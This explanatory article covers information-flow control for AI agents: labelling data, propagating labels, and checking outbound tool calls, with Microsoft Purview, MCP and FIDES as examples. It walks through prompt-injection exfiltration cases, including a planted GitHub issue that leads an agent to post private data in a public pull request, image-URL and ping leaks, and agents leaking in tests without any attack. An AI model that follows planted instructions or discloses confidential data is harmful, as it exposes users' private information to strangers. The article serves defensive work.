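# Data labels that travel with content, as a control on what AI agents send out

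## How AI agents leak data, and what a label is meant to do

Information-flow control keeps confidential data from people and systems not entitled to it. Software labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before anything leaves. The method dates from the 1970s, when armed forces wanted to run secret and ordinary work on the same computer. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere are now adapting it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading files and mail, running programs, sending messages and fetching web pages. An agent can often both read confidential data and send it out during the same task. Exfiltration is the movement of data to a person or system not entitled to it, whether by accident or theft.

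### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that sends an email, and the inputs each tool takes. The model can then write a request to use a tool, called a tool call. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the surrounding software, not the model, runs the operation and feeds the result back into the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The software appends the tool's output to the prompt, queries the model again, and repeats this until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

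What the agent reads therefore accumulates. When the model writes an email, the text it works from can still include a salary figure from a file the agent opened much earlier, along with the user's instructions and whatever strangers wrote on the web pages the agent visited in between. The loop also has a natural checkpoint, because a tool call is only a request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the application decides whether to execute it. Ordinary software, which clever wording cannot persuade, can inspect the request first.

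### The ways out

AI agents can send data through tools designed for that purpose, such as email, chat, comments in shared documents and changes to a code repository, but also through tools that seem only to read. When an agent opens a web page, the site receives the full address the agent requested, and sites commonly log those addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. If the address includes a customer's name, the site's owner now has that name, whatever page comes back.

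An agent can leak data without opening a web page itself. It can put a link or an image in its reply, with the data in the address, and the user's browser will load the image automatically. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, collects eleven attacks on real products, including one of this kind on ChatGPT's Mac app. An attacker's document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent every later conversation to the attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. Chat programs such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor, a security company, observes that the data can therefore leave as soon as the agent replies, without anyone clicking the link.

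Another of the eleven attacks did not use a web page. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown machines, but its developers had exempted "ping", a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. Hidden instructions in a code file got the agent to ping a machine name that contained secret keys. Ping looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

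A security researcher reported the image route to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft responded that May by stopping its Bing chatbot from loading images in general. OpenAI now checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, the product either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. The wider problem remains. In December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on three related methods of stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without a click from the victim.

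### Attacks and mistakes

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. It works because the model receives its user's instructions and everybody else's text as one stream. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and which are data, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around the marking. The people who plant such text are not always criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese company was sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, but says it will stop.

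Agents also leak data when nobody is attacking them. In November 2026 the data-security company Cyberhaven published a test in which agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). The agents had to write public performance reports from confidential board papers and internal reports. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), lists the five models as OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Qwen, and says the agents leaked even when the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and it chose a task that requires agents to produce public output from secret input, so 87% is not an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary office work. The test is still good evidence that instructing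 a model to keep information confidential is a weak control.

Real mistakes can be mundane. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected the variables of the whole computer and exposed live passwords.

A filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found none in the code review or in Cyberhaven's tasks. Costa and colleagues point out that even when all its data comes from trusted sources, a model can misread the user's intentions or make needless tool calls, with consequences like those of an attack. A control that checks the data and where it is going can work without identifying the kind of leak.

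### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an "issue", a bug report or suggestion, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, describes how its researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue to access private data.

They set up a GitHub account with one public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones containing personal projects and sensitive information. The account's owner used Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus and connected to GitHub through the GitHub MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. The server acts through the user's own account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, so the agent could open the private repositories as easily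 as the public one.

The attacker only had to file an issue on the game's repository. It looked like a suggestion for improving the project but contained instructions for an agent. The owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

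Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

This was a staged demonstration on a model from the first half of 2025, with no count of how often the attack succeeded, and it does not show how a current model would respond to the same GitHub issue. But the conditions that made the leak possible do not depend on the model. Nobody had broken into anything, and the MCP server had no bug for GitHub to patch. In his commentary on the case, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Many useful agents have all three.

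Domain-level blocking allows or refuses network connections based on the destination's domain name, usually using a list of permitted domains. It controls which sites an agent can reach, but not what it sends there. In the demonstration, the private data went from GitHub to the model and back to GitHub. Any list that let the agent do its job would have included both, so the data would never have left a permitted domain.

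Other remedies fit the case better but are narrow. Invariant Labs proposed limiting agents to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak but would also block legitimate tasks that need two. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Tokens have recognisable formats, unlike private information such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

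### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reduces the method to three steps and works through the GitHub case with them.

The first is to give every piece of data the agent takes in two labels. The confidentiality label records how secret the data is or exactly who may read it, and the integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. A file from the private repository is labeled private and trusted, while an issue on the public repository is labeled public and untrusted because a stranger could have written it.

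The labels then have to propagate, meaning that anything the agent derives from data gets its label from that data. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of what a model has read influenced a given sentence of its output. As a precaution, the software keeps a context label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far in the task. Once the agent has opened both the planted issue and the private files, its context is labeled both private and untrusted.

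The last step is the outbound check. Before a tool call goes ahead, a program outside the model compares the data's label with its destination, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so the policy stops the leak by forbidding an agent whose context is both private and untrusted from posting there. The check doesn't interrupt an agent that handles only public material or only private material.

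The check blocks the pull request even if the issue completely fools the model, so the software never has to recognise it as malicious. This guarantee depends on the labels being right and on every outgoing channel passing through the check. The exempted ping command shows how easily a channel can be overlooked.

The same steps also guard against leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's other example, Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet entitled to see them. Without a control, the agent might send him the figures. Each message's confidentiality label lists who may read it. Only Alex may read both messages, so the software will not send Marco a reply based on them without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the software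 would send the reply without asking. If Marco works for the same company, a list of permitted domains could not distinguish him from Priya, because their addresses share a domain.

The same check applies to links and images if the software treats them as messages. Microsoft suggests classifying a link as a public channel, equivalent to a post that everyone can read, unless someone has expressly approved its host.

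### Where the method comes from

Military and intelligence organisations classify documents as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret and clear people to read up to a certain level. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to describe this practice mathematically. They gave classifications to running programs as well as files, and insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic" answers about whether a system was secure. Under the two main rules of the resulting Bell-LaPadula model, a program may not read data above its own level or write to anything below that level (Cryptosmith, *MLS Introduction*).

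The ban on writing down guards against the software that people with high clearances run, though it can look like an insult to the people themselves. Cryptosmith gives the example of an attacker who hides a small program in a Confidential document and persuades a Top Secret user to open it. The program runs with that user's permissions and tries to copy Top Secret files to a place where the attacker can read them. The GitHub issue did much the same to an agent. Bell and LaPadula contributed a rule that applies whatever the user or the program intends, and that neither can switch off. However, developers never managed to build systems that enforced it as reliably as the military wanted, and some important defence applications had to write down to work at all.

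Ordinary access control governs who may open a file, but it doesn't track what happens to the contents once a program has read them. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addresses this gap. Its model works for any suitable set of security classes, not only ranked military levels. It specifies which classes may flow into which, and it gives the result of a computation a class at least as strict as those of its inputs. For instance, a report that draws on both medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Denning also showed that if each operation respects the permitted flows, so does any sequence of them. Software can therefore check an agent's tool calls one at a time, provided that it keeps the labels up to date.

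Denning also described a subtler problem, which she called an implicit flow. Suppose *b* is not zero, and a program sets it to zero only when *a* is zero. Anyone who then looks at *b* learns whether *a* was zero, even though the program never copied *a*.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) brought labels to consumer software by modifying Android to automatically label data from sensitive sources, such as the location sensor or the address book. The labels followed the data through program variables, files and messages between apps. When labelled data reached the network, the system logged the label, the app responsible and the destination. In 2010 the team tested 30 popular apps and found that 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. When other kinds of data were included, two thirds of the apps used private information suspiciously. The tracking slowed a demanding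 computation by at most 32% and made no noticeable difference to interactive apps.

TaintDroid showed that labels could follow private data through untrusted apps at a tolerable speed. It recorded what left the phone but did not block it, and apps could evade it through implicit flows. TaintDroid could track which variables went into each result because Android ran the apps' code one instruction at a time. Agents do not offer this advantage, because a language model takes in all its input at once.

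## Attaching a label and keeping it attached

TaintDroid could keep its labels in the phone's memory because its developers had modified the operating system beneath every app. Nobody has that much control over everything an office agent uses. One task may draw on a Word file, an email thread, a database and the output of a command. Each comes through different software, some of which doesn't support labels. If a label is lost, the outbound check may treat secret text as ordinary text.

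### Formal requirements

Security engineers call the link between a label and its data a binding. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its control AC-16, an organisation should label its data, keep the labels with the data in storage, processing and transmission, and audit any changes to the labels. Optional additions include labelling data as people create and combine it, binding labels with digital signatures, and changing a label only through a "regrading mechanism", a trusted program that does little else. A separate control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-16*, covers data that systems exchange.

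NIST leaves the choice of labels to each organisation. It recommends baseline sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, but CSF Tools' *AC-16* shows that none of them includes AC-16, so an organisation can adopt a whole baseline without labelling anything.

NATO's standard STANAG 4774 defines how to write a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 defines how to attach one. Isode (2026), a company that sells messaging software to armed forces, gives an example from a 2025 multinational trial. The label contains the name of the policy it follows, the classification SECRET, permission to release the data to Australia, a creation date, and a review date nine years later. It includes the policy's name because the meaning of SECRET depends on whose rules define it.

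Under STANAG 4778, different parts of a document can have different labels, an old practice called portion marking. The sender's software can also sign the label and the content together, so the recipient can verify that the label is valid and belongs to this content, and that nobody has changed the content since. The signature is optional, and NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) allows bindings of different strengths. Even a signed label doesn't stop an authorised reader from retyping a paragraph into a new, unlabelled file.

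### Four places to keep a label

The simplest place to store a label is the file's own metadata. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that Office stores "sensitivity labels", which organisations define in a product called Purview, as clear text in the metadata of a file or email. The label therefore stays with the file wherever someone saves it, and other companies' programs can read or change it. In Office, a user who lowers or removes a label must by default give a reason, which administrators can read later. This discourages careless changes by people, but the prompt doesn't appear when a program edits the metadata directly, so an agent with permission to modify a file could remove its label without giving a reason.

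Encryption makes the binding stronger. A Purview label can encrypt a file and specify what each person may do with it, such as view it, copy text from it, print it or forward it. Someone without rights can't open the file, so deleting the label gains them nothing. According to Microsoft, changing the label of an encrypted item requires the right to export it or full control over it. But encryption protects the file only until an authorised program opens it. A language model needs readable text, so it receives the text decrypted, and encryption no longer enforces the rights.

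When data comes from an online service instead of a file, the label can go in a field of the message that delivers it. US intelligence agencies have a specification for this, ODNI's *REST Service Encoding Specification for Security Markings*, which puts security markings on web requests and responses so that checkpoints can filter them. The service that sends the data writes the label, and the receiving software reads it. Any program that relays the message could alter or drop the label unless the sender signs it. The model doesn't need write access to the field, and without it a successful prompt injection can't change the label.

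A fourth option is to leave the data unchanged and record its sensitivity in an external register. Purview's Data Map, for example, lets administrators label database assets in a catalogue. GitHub already keeps a similar record of whether each repository is public or private. Someone who can only read the data can't change its entry in the register, and the method works for formats that have no room for metadata. However, the software has to recognise a piece of data to look it up, and a copy in a new location may have no entry.

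The software supporting Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Office, used to look up a file's label by the file's address in Microsoft's cloud storage, so rules based on labels did not apply to files on the user's own disk. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced a change scheduled for April and May 2026 that would make Word, Excel and PowerPoint read the label from the open file and pass it on, wherever the file was stored.

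### From a Purview label to a Copilot answer

Purview is a useful example because it combines several of these methods and many offices already have it. An administrator creates the labels and lists them in order of priority, usually from something like Public up to Highly Confidential. Each document or email can have only one of the organisation's labels, which a person or an automatic rule chooses.

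Copilot answers a user's questions using only items that the user is allowed to open. If a label has encrypted an item, Copilot also checks whether the user has the right to copy text from it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. A user who may view a document but not copy from it gets a link to the document instead of a summary. If that document is open in Word, Copilot won't work there at all. In Outlook, a recipient's Copilot can use a message sent with "Encrypt-Only", which grants EXTRACT, but not one sent with "Do Not Forward", which withholds it.

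Microsoft notes that the person who encrypts an item always keeps every right over it. If the author of a board paper encrypts it, that can therefore keep the paper from colleagues' assistants, but not from the author's own assistant.

Copilot shows the highest-priority label among the sources of its answer. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio do the same and show the label of each cited file, according to Microsoft's *View sensitivity labels in agent responses (preview)*.

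The label can also pass to new documents. If a user asks Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks, to write a Word document based on labelled files, the document inherits the highest-priority label among them, along with protections such as encryption or a "Confidential" footer. Microsoft says this works for new content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, and that the user can replace the inherited label afterwards.

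When Copilot adds text to an existing document, the inherited label replaces a lower-priority label, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, perhaps because the user isn't entitled to use it, it does not add the text. This is a sensible precaution, because adding the text anyway would create an unlabelled copy of labelled material.

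A single ranking cannot express every restriction, though. Suppose one label encrypts documents for the personnel department, another encrypts them for the legal department, and the legal label ranks higher. A report based on both kinds of document inherits the legal label, so lawyers can read information from personnel files they aren't allowed to open. Denning's model would limit the report to people cleared for both kinds of document.

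### When a label restricts Copilot

Organisations can define Purview labels with no protection settings, to see where their sensitive data is. Copilot will summarise a file with such a label for anyone who is allowed to open it, even if the label is "Highly Confidential", and will show the label beside the summary.

To keep the content out of an answer, an organisation can encrypt the file and withhold the EXTRACT right, or write a rule in Purview's data loss prevention system. According to Microsoft, an administrator selects Copilot as the place where the rule applies, names the labels to look for, and sets the rule to stop Copilot from processing items that have them. A change can take up to four hours to take effect. The default policy is no substitute because, according to Microsoft, it looks for sensitive information, such as card numbers, in users' prompts and at first only logs what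 it finds.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) includes a small test of a label rule. The author sent an email labeled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

As that reply suggests, the rule does not hide the item's existence, and a blocked file or email can still appear among the citations. This reveals nothing forbidden to the user, who was already entitled to open the item. But a title like "Leeds office closure" reveals a good deal by itself, and the user may paste the whole answer, citations included, into a message to someone else.

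Both controls act when Copilot reads, and neither checks who will receive the answer. For example, Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Microsoft Teams channel, checks the EXTRACT right of the person who asks but not of everyone else in the channel, so it can summarise a document in front of people who are not allowed to open it. Microsoft says that the agent warns the person asking, and that administrators can turn the agent off but cannot use a data loss prevention rule to stop it summarising labelled files.

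### Gaps in Purview's coverage

Copilot cannot read some unsupported files, which keeps them safe from it but also means it can't help with them. These include files under Double Key Encryption, which Microsoft intends for an organisation's most sensitive data, and password-protected documents that the user has not opened.

Other gaps let Copilot use content without its label, or without the restriction that should come with it. Microsoft and its data loss prevention guide document several:

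- Copilot can read labels from the user's own organisation but not from others. A supplier's label on a contract has no effect on the label of the answer.
- A label on a team or a SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside. If Copilot summarises chat messages from a team labelled Confidential, the summary won't show that label.
- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that arrives through plugins and connectors. Most such data has no Purview label to lose, but data from Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, can have one.
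- The label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the time or the list of people invited. A question about Monday's meetings returns an unlabelled answer, although the fact that two people are meeting may be the secret.
- In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the open tab even when the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the organisation also runs data loss prevention in Edge.
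- Label rules do not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. The system also does not scan the contents of files that a user uploads with a prompt.

Microsoft documents these limits, and administrators can work around some of them, for instance by disconnecting a plugin. They are still a problem for an outbound check that relies on Purview labels, because a missing label may mean either that the data is harmless or that it came from a place where Copilot cannot see labels.

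### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers began to report that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled Confidential, although they had rules to prevent it. In a service notice of 3 February, which Office365ITPros quotes, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the messages were in the user's own folders and neither outlet describes any data leaving an organisation. The spokesperson also said the company's data protection policies had "remained intact". That is harder to accept, because Copilot used emails that the customers' policy was meant to keep out of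 it.

The emails had the right labels throughout, but Copilot failed to act on them in two folders, while apparently handling the other folders correctly. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder would have been an easy test. A company that relies on labels would do well to run such a test itself everywhere it keeps data. The Project Bunny email is a good model because its secret is made up, so no harm is done if the control fails.

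### Labels in MCP messages

Microsoft designed Purview's labels for documents, but agents get much of their data from tools. In June 2026 Microsoft described a prototype that adds labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP messages already have a metadata field, called "_meta". The prototype puts labels in this field, both when the agent calls a tool and when the tool returns a result. A program that doesn't support the labels can ignore them and work as before.

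One label per message would often be too crude. A search of someone's inbox may return a newsletter and a salary offer in one result, and with a single label the newsletter would have to be treated as secret too. The prototype therefore lets a label apply to one part of a message, using JSONPath, a notation for pointing to a place in structured data. The path "$" means the whole message, and "$.arguments.content" means only the text the agent wants to send.

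In Microsoft's example, a call posts news of an upcoming product announcement to a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public. The text of the post has its own label, which marks it as trusted and lists the two accounts that may read it. A part without a label takes the label of its container, and a container without one takes its label from the parts inside, so developers only need to label the parts that differ.

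The tool's own server is the best place to write these labels because it has the information they require. A mail server, for instance, has the list of people who received each message. For servers that do not write labels, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the tool and adds them. To set it up, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a short Python function for each tool that works out the result's labels from the labels of the inputs, and choose or write a policy for each tool's outbound check.

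Microsoft also suggests a method that takes less work, based on hints that MCP tools can already provide about themselves. The software could assume that everything sent to a tool may come back in its result. It could mark results as untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world, and as private if the tool requires a login. These labels would be coarse but would mostly err towards caution. Their accuracy would depend on the hints, which the tool's author writes.

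### What products support

GitHub's MCP server can label its results, whether it runs on the user's computer or GitHub hosts it. The user has to turn labeling on with a connection setting. The server gives each result one overall label, which depends only on whether the repository is public or private.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for labels, which users turn on with another switch. The agent then attaches its current context label to each tool call. When Microsoft described the feature in June, it enforced policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server and did not yet support other MCP servers.

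In Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a tool can return a list of items with a different label on each, so one result can mix public and private data. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and limited to the Python version.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as untrusted but public by default. Microsoft calls this "secure-by-default", which is right for integrity, because untrusted data cannot trigger the most sensitive actions, but for confidentiality it is the most permissive setting. If a developer connects the payroll database without a label, for example, the salaries enter the agent's context as public data, and a check on confidentiality alone would let the agent post them anywhere. The developer can change the default to private, though this blocks more actions.

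As of June 2026, MCP had no standard for labels, though Microsoft said it would work with the MCP community towards a proposal. The prototype stores labels under a name that belongs to GitHub. Without a shared standard, a label written by one company's server is useful only to software built to look for it.

### Where labels get lost

Most label losses happen when text leaves the file or message that held the label. An agent usually converts a document to plain text before passing it to the model, and plain text has no metadata, so the label is lost at this step unless the program that opens the file reads it and stores it separately. The label is also lost when the agent saves its work as a plain text file, or when a user copies an answer into one.

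A screenshot loses the metadata too, but it may keep a visible warning. Purview can add a header, footer or watermark to a document, and these will appear in a picture of the page. NIST distinguishes such "markings", which people read, from labels, which software reads. An outbound check can recognize a marking such as "Confidential" in a screenshot only if it first extracts the words from the image and matches them to a label.

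Shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, are harder to handle. An agent can use one to merge ten files, compress them and rename the result, and the new file may contain no record of where its contents came from. A context label helps if the agent reads a private file and then tries to send something, but not if a single command uploads the file directly, because the contents never pass through the model and so never affect the label. To catch that, the software would have to consider every file the command could open, or track data inside the operating system as TaintDroid did. Microsoft says its method applies to shell commands as well as remote tools, but a command that can do almost anything is much harder to label than one that fetches an issue from GitHub.

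Agents with long-term memory can lose a label between tasks. An agent might read a confidential plan on Monday and save a note about it. On Tuesday it starts a new task with an empty context label and loads the note. If the agent saved only the text, the software has no reason to restrict the note. According to Microsoft, its Agent Framework treats unlabeled content as trusted and public unless the content comes from a tool. If an unlabeled note is loaded without a tool, the framework would therefore treat any confidential information in it as public. It would also treat a planted instruction, like the one in the attack on ChatGPT's memory, as trusted.

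Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Microsoft says that organisations cannot prevent one Channel Agent's answers from being used by another in a different channel, where different people may be present. Passing the label along with the answer would help only if the second agent could interpret it. Purview may label a document Confidential, GitHub's server would label it private, and the prototype for MCP may instead list account numbers that mean nothing outside one company's directory. NIST's catalogue also includes a requirement that the parts of a distributed system interpret labels consistently.

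Armed forces face the same difficulty when they exchange messages with allies. Isode sells software that converts labels from one country's policy to another's, using rules that someone has to write in advance. At the boundary between two networks, a separate program can then refuse any message whose label is missing or does not exactly match one on an approved list. An agent's owner could adopt the same rule, but almost nothing on the public web has a label, so the owner would first have to decide what to do with unlabelled content.

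## Working out the label of what the agent writes

Even when every input has a label, the software must choose one for whatever the agent writes. For example, nobody has classified a new email that draws on a public web page and a confidential contract. Under Denning's 1976 rule, the email's label must be at least as strict as the label of every source. Agent systems apply the same rule to everything the model produces.

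### Combining two labels

The rule works for any labels that form a lattice. In a lattice, labels are ordered by strictness, and any two have a join, which is the single least strict label that is at least as strict as both. A less strict label than the join could let a secret out, and a stricter one would block the text for no reason.

The order doesn't have to rank every pair of labels. In the earlier example of personnel and legal documents, neither label is stricter, because each admits people the other excludes.

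The following combinations are based on the labels that Costa and colleagues use. The letters A to D stand for people.

| What the label records | First source | Second source | Text derived from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | public | secret | secret |
| Who may read it | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C |
| Trust | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
| Who may have written it | A, B, C | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
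| Secrecy and trust together | secret, trusted | public, untrusted | secret, untrusted |

Lists of readers shrink because people may read the derived text only if they were allowed to read every source, so the join is the intersection of the lists. Lists of writers grow because anyone who could have written part of any source may have influenced the result. The last row is the GitHub case, which ends with the strictest of the four possible pairs.

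The order in which the software combines labels doesn't affect the result, and neither does counting the same label twice, so a single context label is enough for a whole task. That label can only stay the same or become stricter, so the more an agent reads, the less it is allowed to do. This problem is known as label creep, and Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that no system design could fully prevent it.

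### The sales email

Microsoft uses reader lists in its example of Alex's unanswered mail. Alex and Priya may read Priya's message with the sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's message. The agent reads both before drafting a reply, so the reply's list of readers is:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

That is why the agent has to ask Alex before replying to Marco. It is not allowed to send the draft to Priya either, although the figures came from her, because the draft might repeat something Marco wrote only to Alex. The calculation does not depend on what the draft contains.

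If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the result would be different:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

Marco could already read everything the agent used, so the reply can go to him automatically. Alex stays on the list in both cases because he is allowed to read everything in his own inbox, and the agent can always report back to him.

Suppose the agent also opens a note from Alex's doctor while going through the inbox. Only Alex and the doctor may read the note, so the list shrinks to {Alex} again. The agent can no longer send the reply to Marco automatically, even if the reply doesn't mention Alex's health.

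### The tracking loop in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that does this bookkeeping while it works. Microsoft released it as part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). In its simplest form, the loop would handle Alex's mail as follows:

1. The conversation starts with the developer's instructions and Alex's request. FIDES normally treats both as trusted and public, which is the least strict label.
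2. The model asks for a tool that reads mail. This request inherits the label of the conversation so far, so it is also trusted and public.
3. The tool returns the messages with their labels. FIDES adds them to the conversation and combines their labels with the existing one. The context label now permits only Alex to read what follows. It also becomes untrusted if any of the messages are.
4. FIDES sends the conversation back to the model. Whatever the model writes next gets the context label, combined with the label of the tool descriptions, which are normally trusted and public.
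5. If the model asks to send an email, that label applies to the choice of tool and to every argument, including the recipient and the text. A separate program compares the labels with the policy before the tool runs.
6. If the tool runs, its result gets the combined label of the request, the arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read. FIDES gives the same label to any stored data that the tool may have changed, then adds the result to the conversation and continues.

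The last step carries labels through storage. If the agent saves a summary of Priya's message in a file, the file gets the summary's label, and a tool that later opens the file passes the label on. This requires FIDES to have advance information about what each tool may read and change, which is hard to provide for shell commands.

The model does not calculate any of these labels, though some later designs show them to the model to help it plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, which is built on FIDES and leaves its enforcement unchanged. FIDES itself can hide a tool's result from the model so that the result doesn't raise the context label.

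### Why a summary keeps its label

If the model translates Priya's message into French, FIDES gives the translation the label {Alex} because the model wrote it in a conversation with that label. FIDES doesn't compare the two texts, so the label is the same even if they share no words. A one-word summary such as "disappointing" would also get that label.

Rewording can defeat a scanner that looks for known patterns in outgoing text. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a sentence covered by a non-disclosure agreement, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication". A model rewrites it as "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project", and then as "Improved login security". A scanner that searches for the name Titan would miss both versions, but the text would keep a label based on its source through any number of rewrites.

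Tracking can also help a program that does inspect the text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which the outbound checker receives a list of every record that may have contributed to a message. The checker can then look for paraphrases of those records and coded references to them, which a scanner given only the message would have little chance of recognising.

A label shows where text came from, but not whether the text still contains anything sensitive. For example, "Improved login security" might be harmless enough to publish even if it came from a confidential source. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) makes this criticism of FIDES, using the example of an agent that reads web pages and writes reports. The data takes the same route whether the agent writes an ordinary report or follows a hidden instruction to include a patient's medical details.

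NeuroTaint compares the meaning of texts and tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without a suspect source. In 400 scenarios that its developers wrote, it found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. However, it analyses logs after the agent has acted, so it can help to explain a leak but can't prevent one. Missing about one flow in fifteen would also be a serious weakness in a control that attackers can test repeatedly.

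Cai and colleagues report a combined score of 0.52 for FIDES, against 0.93. This comparison should carry little weight as a test of blocking. In one example that they say FIDES misses, a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool. But in the loop that Costa and colleagues published, the choice of tool inherits the context label, so FIDES would mark that call as untrusted.

### Why every input counts

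The doctor's note probably had no effect on the reply to Marco. If software could reliably tell which inputs had shaped an answer, it could ignore the labels of the others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists precise label propagation through language models as an open research challenge.

Part of the difficulty is how language models work. They split text into small units called tokens and use a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each token should affect the others. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out that the standard calculation depends only on the tokens' content, not on their source. The paper proposes a new type of model that gives each token one of four origin markers and uses them throughout the calculation. That might help with trust, but four markers could not represent the reader lists of a whole office.

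Another approach is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. This can fail when two passages contain the same information. If two emails both give the sales figure, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear unimportant.

The same thing happens when the model already knows the information from its training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods of tracing influence on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They trained the models on some passages about cybersecurity, then mixed these with passages the models had not seen. The methods had to identify which passages supplied new information. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These are small models. A company's unpublished sales figures are also unlikely to be in any model's training data, so for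 confidential material, duplicate copies are the more likely cause of error.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that scores can also shift unpredictably when the input is reworded or reordered, even though the answer stays the same. Their method gives a passage credit only for information that the rest of the input doesn't provide, so in theory two identical passages both score zero. This is reasonable for explaining an answer without counting the same evidence twice. It would be dangerous for assigning labels, because a secret that appeared in two emails could lose its label.

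Reading what the agents wrote doesn't help either. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), researchers showed coordinated social media comments to some agents in a chain, where each agent passed its conclusions to the next. The comments influenced later agents' judgements, but the agents almost never repeated the comments' claims.

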